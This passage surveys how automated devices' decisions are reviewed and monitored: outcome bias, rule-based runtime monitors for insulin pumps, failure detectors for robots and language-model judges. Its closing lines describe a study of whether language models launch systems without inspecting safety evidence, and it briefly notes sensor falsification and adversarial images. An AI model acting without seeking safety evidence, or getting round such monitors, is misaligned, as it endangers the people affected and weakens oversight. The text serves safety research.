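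Warnings are also weak protection. Hugh and Dekker (2009), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*, concluded that suggested remedies were relatively ineffective, partly because it is hard to hide the outcome from an expert witness. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) advises its staff to consider what was known at the time before they give feedback on a decision. That advice is sensible, but it depends on reviewers ignoring something they know. The outcome should be easier to withhold when a device made the decision, because the record can stop at that moment. Reviewers could then commit to a verdict before they see what happened.

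Reviewers also need a sample of uneventful decisions. Baron and Hershey point out that commissions of inquiry do not usually examine decisions that turned out well. Similarly, if owners report only floods and needless closures, nobody will review the valve that stayed open at 10% and avoided a flood by luck.

When a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision, because bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good ones do. This evidence becomes less valuable as the record of that knowledge becomes more complete.

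### Whose costs count

Whether closing the valve was sound depends on whose costs the reviewer includes. Suppose the valve is in an upstairs flat with tiled floors, and the 2,000 euros of leak damage consists of 300 euros there and 1,700 in the flat below. If only the owner's costs count, staying open at a 10% leak probability costs 30 euros on average and closing costs 36, so the valve should stay open. If the neighbour's costs count too, staying open costs 200 euros on average and closing still costs 36, so it should close.

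The maker has its own interests. If customers return valves that interrupt their showers but rarely blame a valve for a flood, the maker benefits from valves that close less often. It benefits from valves that close more often if insurers sue over floods. Semião and colleagues ask of such devices, "beneficial to whom?", and answer that people and the environment matter more than companies. That rules out profit as the only goal, but it does not resolve conflicts between the owner and the neighbour.

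*Failures in the Loop* (2024), an editorial in an engineering journal, notes that the values of the people affected often conflict, and that some can't be measured on a common scale. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) adds that developers often specify machine-learning software by its efficiency instead of by what the people affected need. Nobody has then decided whose losses count, so the device's behaviour determines this by default.

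Some of these conflicts arise only within a narrow range of probabilities. The owner's break-even probability is 40/340, or about 12%, and the break-even for both households together is about 2%. By either figure, the valve should close above 12% and stay open below 2%, so a reviewer has to take sides only between the two. Designers could publish both figures and say which one the device uses, so that the neighbour can object to that choice.

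### Ethical constraints as limits or weights

Designers can build in concern for a bystander as a weight that other considerations can outweigh, or as a limit that holds regardless of them. Semião and colleagues propose both, with ethical variables in the merit function and inerasable rules, but they do not say which constraints should be variables and which should be rules.

Suppose the valve can only estimate the probability of a fire, and the designers put the cost of cutting off the sprinklers during a fire at 1 million euros. At a 10% leak probability, closing the valve saves 164 euros on average before accounting for the fire risk. A fire probability of 1 in 100,000 adds 10 euros to the expected cost of closing, so the valve still closes. A fire probability of 1 in 1,000 adds 1,000 euros, so the valve stays open.

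Written as a limit, the rule might be that the valve never closes when the probability of fire is above 1 in 10,000. Just above that probability, a valve with a 10% chance of a leak gives up a saving of 164 euros by staying open, as if cutting off the sprinklers during a fire cost at least 1.64 million euros. If the leak is certain, it gives up 2,000 euros, as if the cost were at least 20 million. The implied cost varies because a limit holds however much the device could gain by breaking it, whereas a weight sets one cost for every situation.

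The case for weights is that almost every action carries some small risk. A rule never to risk cutting off the sprinklers in a fire would stop the valve from ever closing, so a workable limit needs a threshold, which someone has to choose. Limits can also conflict. For example, a second rule might require closing the valve to keep water out of the electrical room downstairs.

The case for limits is that a weight works only if the device's probability estimates are right, and those estimates are likely to be worst in rare emergencies. A device that adjusts its own weights could gradually erode a constraint. A clear limit is also easier for reviewers to check, but many limits are unclear. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a British Highway Code rule that drivers who have overtaken should move back to the left as soon as they can without cutting in. How close counts as cutting in depends on the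 speed and the traffic, so applying the limit takes judgement.

Limits therefore suit actions that could do serious harm and that a device can reliably recognise, such as closing while a sensor shows the sprinklers running. Weights make more sense for everyday inconvenience and repairable damage.

### The objection that only outcomes matter

A neighbour with a ruined ceiling may not care that the valve made a reasonable bet. Some of Baron and Hershey's participants said much the same about surgery. One argued that the survivors would not accept "an explanation based on statistics alone". The view may also be more common than their first experiment suggested. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether outcomes should count in judging the bypass decision, only 44 of about 700 people said probably or definitely not. (Even those 44 gave higher ratings after a success.)

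The objection is right that the neighbour's repairs and compensation depend on what happened, and a severe result is a good reason to investigate thoroughly. But the law treats the quality of a decision and the harm that followed as separate matters. Hugh and Dekker explain that a claim of medical negligence in Britain or Australia has to show both that the care fell below the standard accepted at the time and that this caused the damage.

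A reviewer deciding whether to change a valve needs to know how it will perform in future. A single outcome is poor evidence of that, but outcomes should count in judging the valve's policy once there are enough of them. For example, two valves might face the same alarms, where each alarm has a 10% chance of signalling a real leak. One valve always closes and the other always stays open. After one alarm, the valve that stays open has done better nine times out of ten, although its policy is far worse. After seven alarms, the valve that closes is slightly more likely than not to have done better overall, and after 30 the probability is about 96%.

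This reply has two weaknesses. A low average loss can hide the fact that the same neighbour bears it every time, which is a reasonable objection to the policy even if each decision minimises the total loss. Some grave decisions are also too rare for outcomes to accumulate. A device may have to choose only once in its life whether to cut off the water during a fire, so a reviewer has to judge that choice on the stakes, the odds and the limits alone.

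## Checking decisions against written rules while the device runs

Engineers can express a limit as a rule that a machine can check. The rule names an action and a situation in which the device must not take it. The artificial pancreas has become a common test case for such rules. It treats people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, software calculates an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can kill a person within hours, and nobody can remove it once the pump has delivered it.

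### From a dangerous action to a written rule

In Leveson's hazard analysis, analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that are dangerous in a given context even when the device carries them out correctly. For example, raising insulin is usually appropriate after a meal but dangerous when glucose is low and falling.

In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a definition that software can apply. They divide a patient's possible states into a safe region, a hazardous region and an intermediate region, from which at least one action would still lead back to safety. A command is unsafe if it puts the patient in the intermediate region and a hazard follows while the command can still have an effect.

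To write the rules, clinicians and analysts begin with the accidents they want to prevent, such as a seizure from low glucose, and the hazards that can cause them, which are too much and too little insulin. They choose to track the glucose level, the amount of insulin still active in the body, and how fast each is changing. They then list the combinations of context and command (raise, lower or keep the insulin rate, or stop insulin) and mark those that could lead to a hazard.

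Each marked combination becomes a formula in signal temporal logic, a language for exact statements about measurements that change over time. A simplified rule against raising insulin at the wrong moment is:

G((glucose < 70 ∧ trend < 0) → ¬raise)

Glucose is in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and doctors usually count anything below 70 as low. The formula means that the controller never raises insulin when glucose is below 70 and falling. The version Zhou and colleagues used also accounts for active insulin and compares glucose with the patient's target instead of 70.

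Each operator in the logic has a meaning and a rule for calculating robustness, the margin by which a statement is true or false.

| Operator | Meaning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| x > c | The measurement x is above c | x − c |
| ¬A | A is false | Minus the robustness of A |
| A ∧ B | A and B are both true | The smaller of the two |
| A ∨ B | At least one of A and B is true | The larger of the two |
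| A → B | If A is true, so is B | The larger of minus A's robustness and B's |
| G A | A is true throughout the time window | The smallest value in the window |
| F A | A is true at some point in the window | The largest value in the window |
| A U B | B becomes true in the window, and A is true until then | For each moment, the smaller of B's value then and A's lowest value before it; then the largest of these |

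A subscript sets the time window, so F[0,30] means "at some point in the next 30 minutes". *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents software that builds monitors automatically from such formulas. The software also handles the operators' past-time counterparts, such as H for "always up to now".

### By how much a rule holds or fails

If a rule requires glucose to stay above 70, readings of 95, 82 and 74 have margins of 25, 12 and 4. The "always" operator, G, takes the smallest margin, so the rule's robustness is 4. If the next reading is 66, its margin is −4 and the robustness falls to −4. The rule holds when robustness is positive and fails when it is negative. The shrinking margin gives some warning of the failure, which a yes-or-no result would not.

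Robustness can also rank alarms by severity, as *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026) proposes for a robot that watches over patients. But ranking needs a common scale. Suppose glucose is 66 mg/dL and falling by 2 at each reading, and the controller raises insulin by 0.3 units an hour. The condition "low and falling" holds by a margin of 2, while the ban on raising insulin fails by 0.3, so the rule has a robustness of −0.3. The rule about staying above 70 has a robustness of −4, but the two figures can't be compared directly because one is in units of insulin per hour and the other is in mg/dL. Someone has to choose how to convert between them, which brings back the problem of weights.

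A rule can also hold only because its condition never arose. If a patient's glucose never drops below 90, the rule against raising insulin when glucose is low has a robustness of at least 20, whatever the controller did. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe a variant of the logic that separates a device's inputs from its outputs. This variant gives an infinite output robustness here, so an engineer can tell that the run never tested the rule.

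The variant also scores some violations more sensibly. In one example, a device had to respond to a request, and its response fell 2 short of the required level. Ordinary robustness was only −1, because the request was 1 above the level at which the rule applied. Had the request been slightly weaker, the device would not have had to respond. Output robustness was −2, matching the shortfall in the response. Output robustness is the better measure for judging decisions because a controller can choose a dose but not the patient's glucose.

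Ordinary robustness also does not account for duration. With a lower limit of 70, a dip to 66 scores −4 whether it lasts five minutes or five hours, but clinical targets concern total time. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator that can express such targets, for example that glucose should be below 70 for less than 4% of a day. With a reading every five minutes, a day has 288 readings, so at most 11 can be low. A monitor can sometimes determine the result before the day ends. If five readings have been low and only six remain, the patient will meet the target even if all six are low.

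### Tests on simulated patients

Zhou and colleagues wrote 12 rules but left some thresholds open, such as how much active insulin is too much, because the right values differ between patients. They learned these thresholds from simulations in which they deliberately corrupted the controller. An optimisation method set each threshold as close as possible to the values seen in hazardous runs while still covering all of them.

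The researchers tested the monitor on two simulated systems. One paired OpenAPS, an open-source controller, with Glucosym, a simulator based on data from 10 adults. The other paired Basal-Bolus, a simpler controller, with UVA-Padova, a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for preclinical tests. Each run covered about 12 hours without meals or exercise and included one temporary fault, such as a frozen glucose value, a dose set to zero or an error added to a variable. The researchers ran 882 fault scenarios for each of 20 simulated patients. The faults led to hazards in 33.9% of the Glucosym runs and 39.3% of the UVA-Padova runs, but the figure for individual Glucosym patients ranged from 6.7% to 92.4%.

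The researchers compared their monitor with six others. One applied general medical guidelines, such as keeping glucose between 70 and 180. Another used a physiological model to predict the next glucose value. A third had the same 12 rules without learned thresholds, and the remaining three were machine-learning classifiers. The main measure was the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed hazards. A perfect monitor scores 1.

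| Monitor | OpenAPS with Glucosym | Basal-Bolus with UVA-Padova |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with learned thresholds | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Same rules without learned thresholds | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Medical guidelines | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Physiological model | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Decision tree | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Simple neural network | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Neural network for time series | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The abstract reports an "up to 1.4 times increase" in F1. This compares the learned rules' score of 0.98 with the weakest baseline's 0.41, a rise of 141%, or about 2.4 times the baseline's score. That baseline was easy to beat because it raised alarms for 99% of harmless samples in UVA-Padova. The physiological model scored 0.96 there, almost as good as the learned rules, and fell well behind only in Glucosym.

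The monitor does worse when scored on whole runs instead of single readings. It raised a false alarm in 12% of hazard-free runs in Glucosym and 10% in UVA-Padova, and its F1 scores fell to 0.83 and 0.87. The tests also used the same kinds of faults as those used to learn the thresholds, so the results give little evidence of how the monitor would handle unfamiliar faults.

For three patients, thresholds learned from other people missed between 21% and 28% of hazardous samples, while thresholds learned for each patient missed at most 2%. However, engineers need several days of data from the patient or a simulation before they can set these personal thresholds.

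The researchers then let the monitor override the controller. It stopped insulin when it predicted an overdose and gave a fixed maximum amount when it predicted too little. This prevented 54.0% of the hazards and caused eight new ones. Using the decision tree's alarms instead prevented 40.3% but caused 227 new hazards, because so many of the alarms were false. Using the physiological model prevented only 4.3%. Timing explains much of this, since the learned rules warned of hazards about two hours ahead on average, at least 1.6 hours earlier than the physiological model. Even an early alarm could not save every patient, because a pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

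The same group later tried to improve the corrections. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which neural networks predict glucose over the next half hour and the next two hours. If predicted glucose leaves the range from 70 to 180, a search algorithm plans a gradual return, and another network converts that plan into doses. The written rules are applied during training, when that network is penalized for doses that conflict with them. The penalty makes such doses rarer but, unlike a check at runtime, cannot block them.

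In 6,545 simulated runs that had ended in a hazard without correction, KnowSafe brought 92.8% back to safety. Rules alone corrected 50.9%, partly because they specified the direction of a correction but not its size. A system with the same design that learned only from data corrected 52.7%. KnowSafe also intervened needlessly in 5.4% of 11,095 harmless runs, without causing a new hazard. Route planning accounted for only about four points of KnowSafe's lead over the other two systems, since a version with the same prediction networks but no planning reached 88.5%.

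Zhou and colleagues could not safely try the corrections on patients, so they used real patients' records only to test the glucose predictions. The typical error was 6.35 mg/dL on data from a trial with 45 people and 7.69 mg/dL on records from OpenAPS users. In the simulators, it ranged from 0.38 to 7.20 mg/dL.

### Newer monitors and tests on people

More recent work accounts for uncertainty in the predictions. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calculates robustness for a band of possible glucose values. For example, a rule might require glucose to stay above 70. If the band is 60 to 80 at one moment, the margin is between −10 and 10. If the band is 40 to 65 at a later moment, the margin is between −30 and −5. The range for the whole period uses the lower of the two minimums and the lower of the two maximums.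 Here that is −30 to −5, so the rule fails even in the best case. If the range included zero, the result would be inconclusive.

In tests on 30 virtual patients, this monitor gave an average warning of 19 to 23 minutes, depending on the age group. A monitor that used only the average prediction gave 1 to 11 minutes. The F1 score rose from 0.54 to 0.93 for adults and from 0.88 to 0.90 for children, but it fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for adolescents, whose simulated glucose varied more. (These scores count correct predictions that a rule will hold, so they are not comparable with those in the table above.)

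Work from 2026 still relies heavily on simulation. *SENTIL* (2026) presents a tool that checks how likely a rule is to hold. In one example, designers simulated 1,000 days of insulin delivery, then reduced the controller's response to high glucose from 0.05 to 0.038 units of insulin per mg/dL. In *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) pass each dose from a learned controller through a fixed layer that keeps it within programmed bounds.

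*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar limit on one person. Its software lets a neural network choose insulin doses while a simple controller calculates its own. The network's doses may exceed the simple controller's by no more than three hours' worth of background insulin. During the one-week test, the software used the simple controller's commands instead of the network's 27.1% of the time. The user's glucose was in the healthy range 97.2% of the time, compared with 96.3% before the network was added.

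One person's results over a week cannot establish that the limit is safe. The researchers tested it more severely in simulation by making the network output ten times the right dose. Without the limit, 21 virtual patients had low glucose all the time, but with it they spent an average of 78% of the time in the healthy range.

### Rules that span connected devices

The sensor, phone and pump in an artificial pancreas exchange messages by radio, so they form a small network. Runtime verification works the same way for connected devices as for a single device, except that the monitor must first combine reports from several sources. Each device sends its readings and events, software converts them into signals on a common timeline, and the monitor updates its verdict as they arrive. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* describes a system that represents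 blood pressure as a continuous signal and taking a pill as a yes-or-no signal. A rule can then require blood pressure to respond within a set interval after the pill.

GlucOS applies a simpler rule between devices, requiring messages to the pump to match the doses the controller ordered. If faulty driver software sent an order for 3 units twice, the patient would receive 6. Venugopalan and colleagues tested the monitor by attaching a pump to a stuffed animal and altering the driver to add, drop and change commands. The monitor caught every alteration and raised no false alarms during a week of normal use by one person.

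Where the monitor runs also matters. GlucOS originally sent low-glucose alerts through a separate app that relied on a cloud service. A participant on a canoe trip lost internet access and could not get alerts, so the researchers moved the alert software into the main app on the phone.

Mismatched clocks can cause errors that are harder to notice. Suppose a front door must unlock within five seconds of a smoke alarm sounding, but the alarm's clock is three seconds ahead of the lock's. If the door takes seven seconds, the recorded delay is four seconds, and the rule appears to hold. When the clocks may differ by up to three seconds in either direction, the monitor can confirm success only if the recorded delay is at most two seconds, and failure only if it is more than eight. It should report "unknown" for any other delay, or if the message from the lock never arrives.

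### Comparing the device with a digital twin

Rules can also refer to a prediction. A digital twin is a model of a particular device and its surroundings that receives the device's data and runs alongside it. A monitor compares the twin's predictions with what the sensors measure and looks for large or persistent differences. Zhou and colleagues used a running total of this kind to detect tampering with KnowSafe's sensors:

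S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + |x(t) − x̂(t)| − b)

Here x(t) is the measured value, x̂(t) is the prediction and b is an allowance for ordinary error. If b is 3 and successive errors are 2, 5, 7 and 6, the running total is 0, 2, 6 and then 9. With a threshold of 8, the alarm comes at the fourth reading, although no single error reached 8.

The insulin-delivery software GlucOS calculates how much the user's glucose should have changed, given the insulin delivered, and compares this with the sensor readings. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than expected, the software stops delivering insulin. If the mismatch lasts more than two hours, it alerts the user and switches to manual control.

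Over 90 days, one user's glucose was outside the expected range 9.0% of the time. Forty-nine of these mismatches lasted at least 30 minutes, but none lasted longer than 65, so the software never switched to manual control for this reason. The researchers reviewed the most recent week with the user and found that exercise explained all five of its long episodes. Exercise lets the body use glucose without insulin, which the calculation did not allow for. The mismatches therefore showed that the model was temporarily wrong about the user, not that the earlier doses had been unreasonable. Pausing insulin could still be sensible, because the next dose would be based on the same incorrect model.

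A twin can also check a proposed action before the device takes it. The physiological model in the 2021 tests did this by predicting the glucose level that would follow each dose. It predicted only one step ahead, about five minutes, which helps explain why its alarms usually came too late for a correction to work.

### What a monitor cannot settle

A finite record cannot settle every statement. A single low reading refutes "glucose never falls below 70", but no number of good days proves it. No amount of waiting refutes "glucose will eventually return to normal", though one normal reading proves it. No finite record can prove or refute "after every low reading, glucose eventually returns to normal", because another low reading might still come, and so might a recovery.

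If a rule sets a deadline, such as requiring glucose to return to normal within 30 minutes of a low reading, a monitor can detect when the rule is broken. It may have to wait the full 30 minutes to decide each case, though, and nested time windows add up. Checking that, at every moment in the next hour, a normal reading follows within 30 minutes can take 90 minutes. Yamaguchi and colleagues convert such rules into equivalent ones about the past, so that the monitor gives its result at the end of the window. By then it is too late to stop the original decision, so a monitor that blocks actions in advance has to use rules about the present and past, or rely on predictions.

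The monitor's verdict also depends on the sensor readings. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* describes a 10-year-old boy whose glucose sensor gave falsely low readings when something pressed on it. His carers intervened on 12 of 14 observed nights, though not necessarily because of false readings each time. A monitor using those readings could flag a reasonable dose or withhold insulin the boy needed.

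Falsely high glucose readings can be dangerous. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* reports that an insulin system on a test platform delivered more insulin when its sensor data was falsified. A monitor connected to the same sensor would have judged the larger dose by the same false data. KnowSafe's main results depend on trustworthy readings. When Zhou and colleagues simulated attacks on the sensors and reconstructed the readings from earlier data, KnowSafe's success rate fell from 92.8% to 88.7%.

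There may also be no rule to apply. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta point out in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) that people's interactions with glucose controllers and similar devices can take the devices into unknown operating conditions.

### Who writes the rules, and which one wins

Clinicians can identify dangerous states, but few write temporal logic. In the 2021 monitor, clinicians helped name the hazards, analysts chose the measurements and contexts, and an optimisation method set the thresholds. This makes it unclear who has approved the final rule. A clinician who agrees that the controller should not raise insulin when too much is already active has not necessarily approved the threshold that an algorithm later chose. Someone should show the clinician the learned threshold and the cases it would allow.

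*Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* takes its rules from the care pathways that hospitals use to guide treatment. These pathways have medical authority and already contain safe ranges, time windows and the order of actions. Reviewers can check each rule against its source. However, staff can depart from a pathway when a patient needs something different, and a rule written as a formula allows that only if its writer included the exception.

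Users may also want to adjust the rules. Six students with type 1 diabetes tried GlucOS's low-glucose alerts for two months, and five of them changed the settings. The group's average time with low glucose fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, but a before-and-after comparison of six people is weak evidence that the alerts caused the drop. Letting users adjust an alert is also less risky than letting them adjust a limit that blocks an overdose.

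Like the water valve's limits, an insulin controller's rules can conflict. Suppose one rule requires insulin with every meal and another forbids raising insulin while glucose is low and falling. If a patient's glucose is 65 and falling when a meal starts, the controller will break one of the rules whatever it does. Before release, engineers can use software to search for situations in which every available action breaks a rule. If they find one, they have to narrow one of the rules or decide which takes priority.

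Sometimes the priority between rules is only implicit in the program. Dong and colleagues built a controller that reduces background insulin if glucose might fall below 70 and increases it if glucose might rise above 180. When the predicted range is very wide, such as 60 to 190, both rules apply. The published algorithm checks for low glucose first, so it cuts background insulin to 80% of the usual rate. This is reasonable because low glucose is the more immediate danger, but it results from the order of the rules in the code. Dong and colleagues leave explicit priorities between rules to future work.

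## Detecting doubtful decisions that no rule covers

Engineers can rank their rules, but a device will still meet situations that no rule covers. A monitor then has no rule to check the decision against, so it can only look for signs that tend to accompany bad decisions. These signs are reasons to suspect a decision, but they don't prove it was bad.

### Four warning signs and how to compute them

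Suppose a pet door has a camera and opens for the owner's cat but not for foxes. Its software learned to recognise the cat from photographs, not from a written rule.

One warning sign is an input unlike the training data. Engineers can measure simple properties of the training photographs, such as brightness, and flag any new image that is more extreme than 99% of them. They can also examine the list of numbers, called features, that the neural network computes from each image. The further a new image's features lie from those of the training images, the more unfamiliar it is. Engineers usually account for normal variation when measuring this distance. For example, if a feature averages 120 with a standard deviation of 15, a value of 165 is three standard deviations away. A simpler method finds the smallest box that contains the training features and flags any image whose features fall outside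 it.

Disagreement among answers is another sign of a doubtful decision. Engineers can train several networks from different random starting points and compare their answers. For robots, researchers often draw several actions from a single model instead and calculate their variance. Three proposed gripper positions of 9, 10 and 11 centimetres have a variance of 1, while positions of 4, 10 and 16 have a variance of 36. Agreement is only weak evidence that a decision is sound, because networks trained on the same photographs can make the same mistake.

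A model may also give its own answer a low probability. If that probability is p, a simple measure of doubt is −log p. It is 0.05 when p is 95% and 1.6 when p is 20%. This works only if the model is well calibrated, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks are often overconfident when they are wrong.

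Finally, a monitor can look for behaviour that departs from a learned pattern, as HAWatcher, a 2021 research system for smart homes, does. It derives likely relations between events from the home's automation apps, for example that a lamp comes on after a sensor detects motion. It keeps the relations that fit the home's past events and raises an alarm when later events break one. The cause might be a lost message or a resident who unplugged the lamp, so a person still has to find out whether anything went wrong.

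### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A device can handle an unfamiliar input well and a familiar one badly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The network labelled 93.7% of the original photographs correctly. As the researchers brightened the photographs in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%.

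| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Original photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | Original photograph of a frog, labelled "ship" |
| **Unfamiliar input** | The same cat, heavily brightened, still labelled "cat" | A ship, heavily brightened, labelled "plane" |

A detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject the brightened cat, which the network labelled correctly, and accept the mislabelled frog. It is also unclear when an input becomes unfamiliar. After the first step of brightening, the network still labelled four out of five photographs correctly.

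Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here x is an input, f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) is the correct output. An ideal monitor accepts everything in D and rejects everything else. The ideal monitor depends on the model, since another model would make different mistakes.

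To see how much the distinction matters, the researchers simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs and tested it with two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets showed kinds of object the networks had not learned. Others contained images that were altered, such as by blurring, or manipulated by an attacker to fool the network. With new kinds of object, the detector typically caught less than 93% of the network's errors, because the rest occurred on familiar images. With altered and manipulated images, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct outputs.

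Physical devices have the same problem. School buses were familiar to Waymo's cars, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would presumably have raised no alarm when the cars drove past one. Checking for wrong outputs can also miss an unsound decision. For example, the pet door could identify the cat correctly and still open while a fox stood right behind it.

Dario and colleagues tested how well different monitors work together on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the planned limits. Another compared the image's brightness, saturation and two similar properties with those of the training images. A third drew boxes around the network's internal features for correct detections. The network erred on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images, under a strict standard for how closely it had to outline the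 runway. The table gives each result as a share of all the images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image appearance | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The monitors complemented one another and together caught about half of the errors. But the network had correctly handled about three in four of the images they rejected. When the researchers added a little random noise to the images, the appearance monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many good outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

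Another proposal for landing systems, from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), is to identify the internal features that the network relies on to locate the runway. If these features are missing, the system should discard the output, even when the image looks normal and the network is confident.

### Detecting when a robot is failing

Unfamiliarity is an even weaker sign for robots that are supposed to take on new tasks. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for these models, they succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks they have trained on but only 30–60% at new ones. A monitor that treated every new task as a failure would stop many attempts that were going well.

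SAFE instead learns to recognize failure from the model's internal features. At each step, a small network turns these features into a number between 0 and 1. One version of the detector adds these numbers up, so outputs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8 give running scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.7. The training data consists of complete attempts, each labeled only as a success or a failure.

The table compares SAFE with other warning signs in four simulated settings, using tasks that the detectors had not trained on. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. Only the best version of each method is shown.

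| Warning sign | Average on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Low confidence (two settings only) | 61.6% |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 70.8% |
| Inconsistency between successive plans (three settings only) | 73.7% |
| Distance from features of past attempts | 73.9% |
| SAFE | 78.0% |

One simulator ended an attempt as soon as the robot succeeded but let failures run to the time limit, so a detector that only counted seconds would have scored perfectly. This could have made these results meaningless, so the researchers cut all attempts at a task to the length of the shortest.

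SAFE was less successful on a real robot arm. The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth. No detector scored above 64% on new tasks. The researchers suspect that failures at these more varied tasks had less in common.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, a system that learns to detect robot failures from successful attempts alone, because a robot can fail in too many ways to collect examples of them all. Even when it only has to put a square piece on a peg, it can drop the piece early or late, tilt it or never pick it up. In the most reliable version, a network learns to convert observations from successful attempts into numbers that look like random noise centred on zero. An unusual observation produces numbers further from zero, and the sum of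 their squares is the warning score.

The researchers tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on two-armed robots that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy a user would get, because they average the best-performing score in each setting, and a user would have to pick one in advance.

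FAIL-Detect's best scores usually raised the alarm before a successful attempt would have finished. A rival method, which samples 256 possible plans at each step and checks whether successive plans agree, usually raised it after that point. It also took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for FAIL-Detect. In one simulated example, FAIL-Detect's alarm came as the square slipped from the gripper, which is useful for stopping the robot but too late to save the grip. SAFE compared its alarms with the moment a person thought each failed attempt had gone wrong, and found that alarms could come earlier. In its examples from the real arm, however, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped.

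Both detectors learn from results, so they predict failure, which isn't the same as an unsound decision.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

A warning score needs a threshold. SAFE and FAIL-Detect both set theirs by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past successes to limit false alarms. In its simplest form, an engineer records the highest score in each of n successful attempts and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. If α is the acceptable false-alarm rate, the threshold is the score in position k:

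k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 successful attempts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, k is 95. If a new successful attempt takes place under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the old scores. Only five of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

The robot detectors use a threshold that changes during the attempt, because a score that is normal near the end may be alarming at the start. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of past successful attempts plus a margin.

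This guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the detector will catch any particular share of failures. A detector that produced random scores would also satisfy it, while catching only about 5% of failures. The limit applies to each attempt as a whole, so a robot that succeeds 200 times a day could still raise ten false alarms a day.

The guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same, so new tasks or gradual changes in the device or its surroundings can break it. When SAFE applied thresholds from familiar tasks to new ones, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of five test settings. The problem was more extreme when Xu and colleagues gave their robots a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, or a towel in a new colour. With thresholds from ordinary conditions, most detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly every success as a failure. The researchers point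 out that many of those successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved a flag. Thresholds based on successes under the new conditions are meant to solve this, but someone has to collect those successes first.

### Language models as judges

A device can be misled by an unusual combination of familiar objects, even when it recognises each one correctly. For example, a self-driving car may detect traffic lights being carried on a truck and brake for them, although they are not controlling traffic. Trucks and traffic lights are both common on the road, so the statistical signs may all look normal despite this semantic anomaly.

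*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a monitor for these cases. It gives a language model a list of the objects the device has observed and prompts it to reason step by step about whether any could cause an error. The researchers tested the monitor on a simple driving system and on a learned policy for handling objects. It recognised semantic anomalies effectively, and its descriptions of them generally agreed with human reasoning. In a real car, how often it flags ordinary scenes would matter just as much as how well it recognises anomalies.

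Speed is another difficulty. *SAFE* notes that querying a large model adds considerable delay when a robot must act in real time. A language model may therefore be more useful for slower decisions, or for sorting decisions that a person will review later.

A language model could also judge the reasons a device gives for its decision, if the device can state any. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) gives reason for caution. The study tested four language models on 900 text scenarios in fields such as healthcare and fraud detection. In each, the model could inspect safety evidence or launch a system straight away. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150 and cancelling earned nothing.

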